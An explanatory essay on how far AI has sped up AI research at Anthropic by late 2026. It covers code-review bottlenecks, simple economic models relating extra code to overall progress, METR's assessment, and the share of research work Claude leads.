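The interview and the October report can both be right. Research gets harder over time, so AI might do a large and growing share of the work just to keep progress at its old rate. AI would then be a major factor in each new model even though the trend had not changed. More frequent releases are not evidence of faster progress either, since a company can release four small improvements in the time it used to take to release one large one. A measured trend is better evidence about acceleration than an executive's general statement, though both come from a company describing itself.

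### Why much more code can bring only a little more progress

Writing code is one of several steps in improving a model. Someone also decides what to build, a person or program reviews the code, the company runs an experiment, and someone interprets the result. Writing code faster does not speed up these other steps.

Code review was one of the first steps to become a problem at Anthropic. Suppose an engineer used to merge ten changes a week, each taking two hours to write and half an hour for a colleague to review. If Claude now writes the code and the number of changes rises eightfold, the 80 changes need 40 hours of review, a full working week for one person. The company can review less carefully, merge fewer changes or automate the review.

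Anthropic has automated part of its code review, and a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before anyone can merge it. When the company ran this reviewer on old code, it estimated that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. Some of the best engineers in the field had missed those bugs.

Human attention had also become the bottleneck for agents' work outside code review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came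 from agents waiting for a person, which a faster model would not shorten. It also reports that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

METR argues in a note that eight times as much code makes it plausible that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive. A simple formula gives a similar answer. If coding has a weight of s in a researcher's output, and extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, then eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^s. Output doubles if s is one-third, but rises by only about 50% if s is one-fifth. Amdahl's law assumes that extra code cannot make up for other work. Under that assumption, coding eight times as fast would raise output by about 40% if coding had taken a third of the time.

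Cotra describes two steps in which a gain in researchers' output shrinks further before it improves the models. First, research requires compute for experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, multiplying labor by nine multiplies research effort by only three, the square root of nine. Second, models also improve when companies train them with more compute. If better software and more training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and software now improves three times as fast while compute grows as before, overall progress is twice as fast.

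| Increase in researchers' labor | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

On these assumptions, if an eightfold rise in code doubled researchers' output, overall progress would speed up by only about 20%. The fourfold gain that employees reported in March would speed it up by 50%.

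By the same reasoning, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, as METR estimates, it must have multiplied the researchers' labor by far more than two. Cotra estimates that it multiplied their labor by four to nine at the start of the acceleration and perhaps by ten now, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is better than having ten times as many researchers, since large teams have to coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models. That is close to Cotra's figure, which is encouraging, but Cotra's calculation is rough and the staff's figure is the kind of self-report that METR has criticized.

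Davidson argues that the observed speedup also rules out the strongest versions of the view that a shortage of compute for experiments limits research, in which extra labor is nearly useless without more chips. The argument holds only if METR is right that AI labor caused most of the speedup, and if compute for experiments did not also start growing faster. Davidson still thinks a compute shortage could slow progress later. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

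### What people still did in late 2026

METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without any human help. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life", which suggested such contributions might come soon.

AI often did most of the work in the parts that people had handed over. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic. An engineer decided that Claude should investigate and gave it a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally have taken two or three days.

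People made most of the larger decisions of this kind. At Anthropic they chose the research goals and supplied most of the research judgment. They also answered agents' questions, reviewed their work and built tools to track what the agents were doing. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers had come to value autonomy and judgment more relative to technical expertise, and that junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of the company's hiring.

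In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee it and how they allocate compute. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic. This share is more informative than a count of lines of code because it reflects who directs the work as well as who writes the code. But it depends on what the company counts as leading, and the tasks Claude leads may matter more or less than the others.

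Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to delegate as the earlier ones. People probably delegated the easiest tasks first, so the last few percent could take much longer than the trend implies. These remaining tasks are likely to include choosing what to build next.
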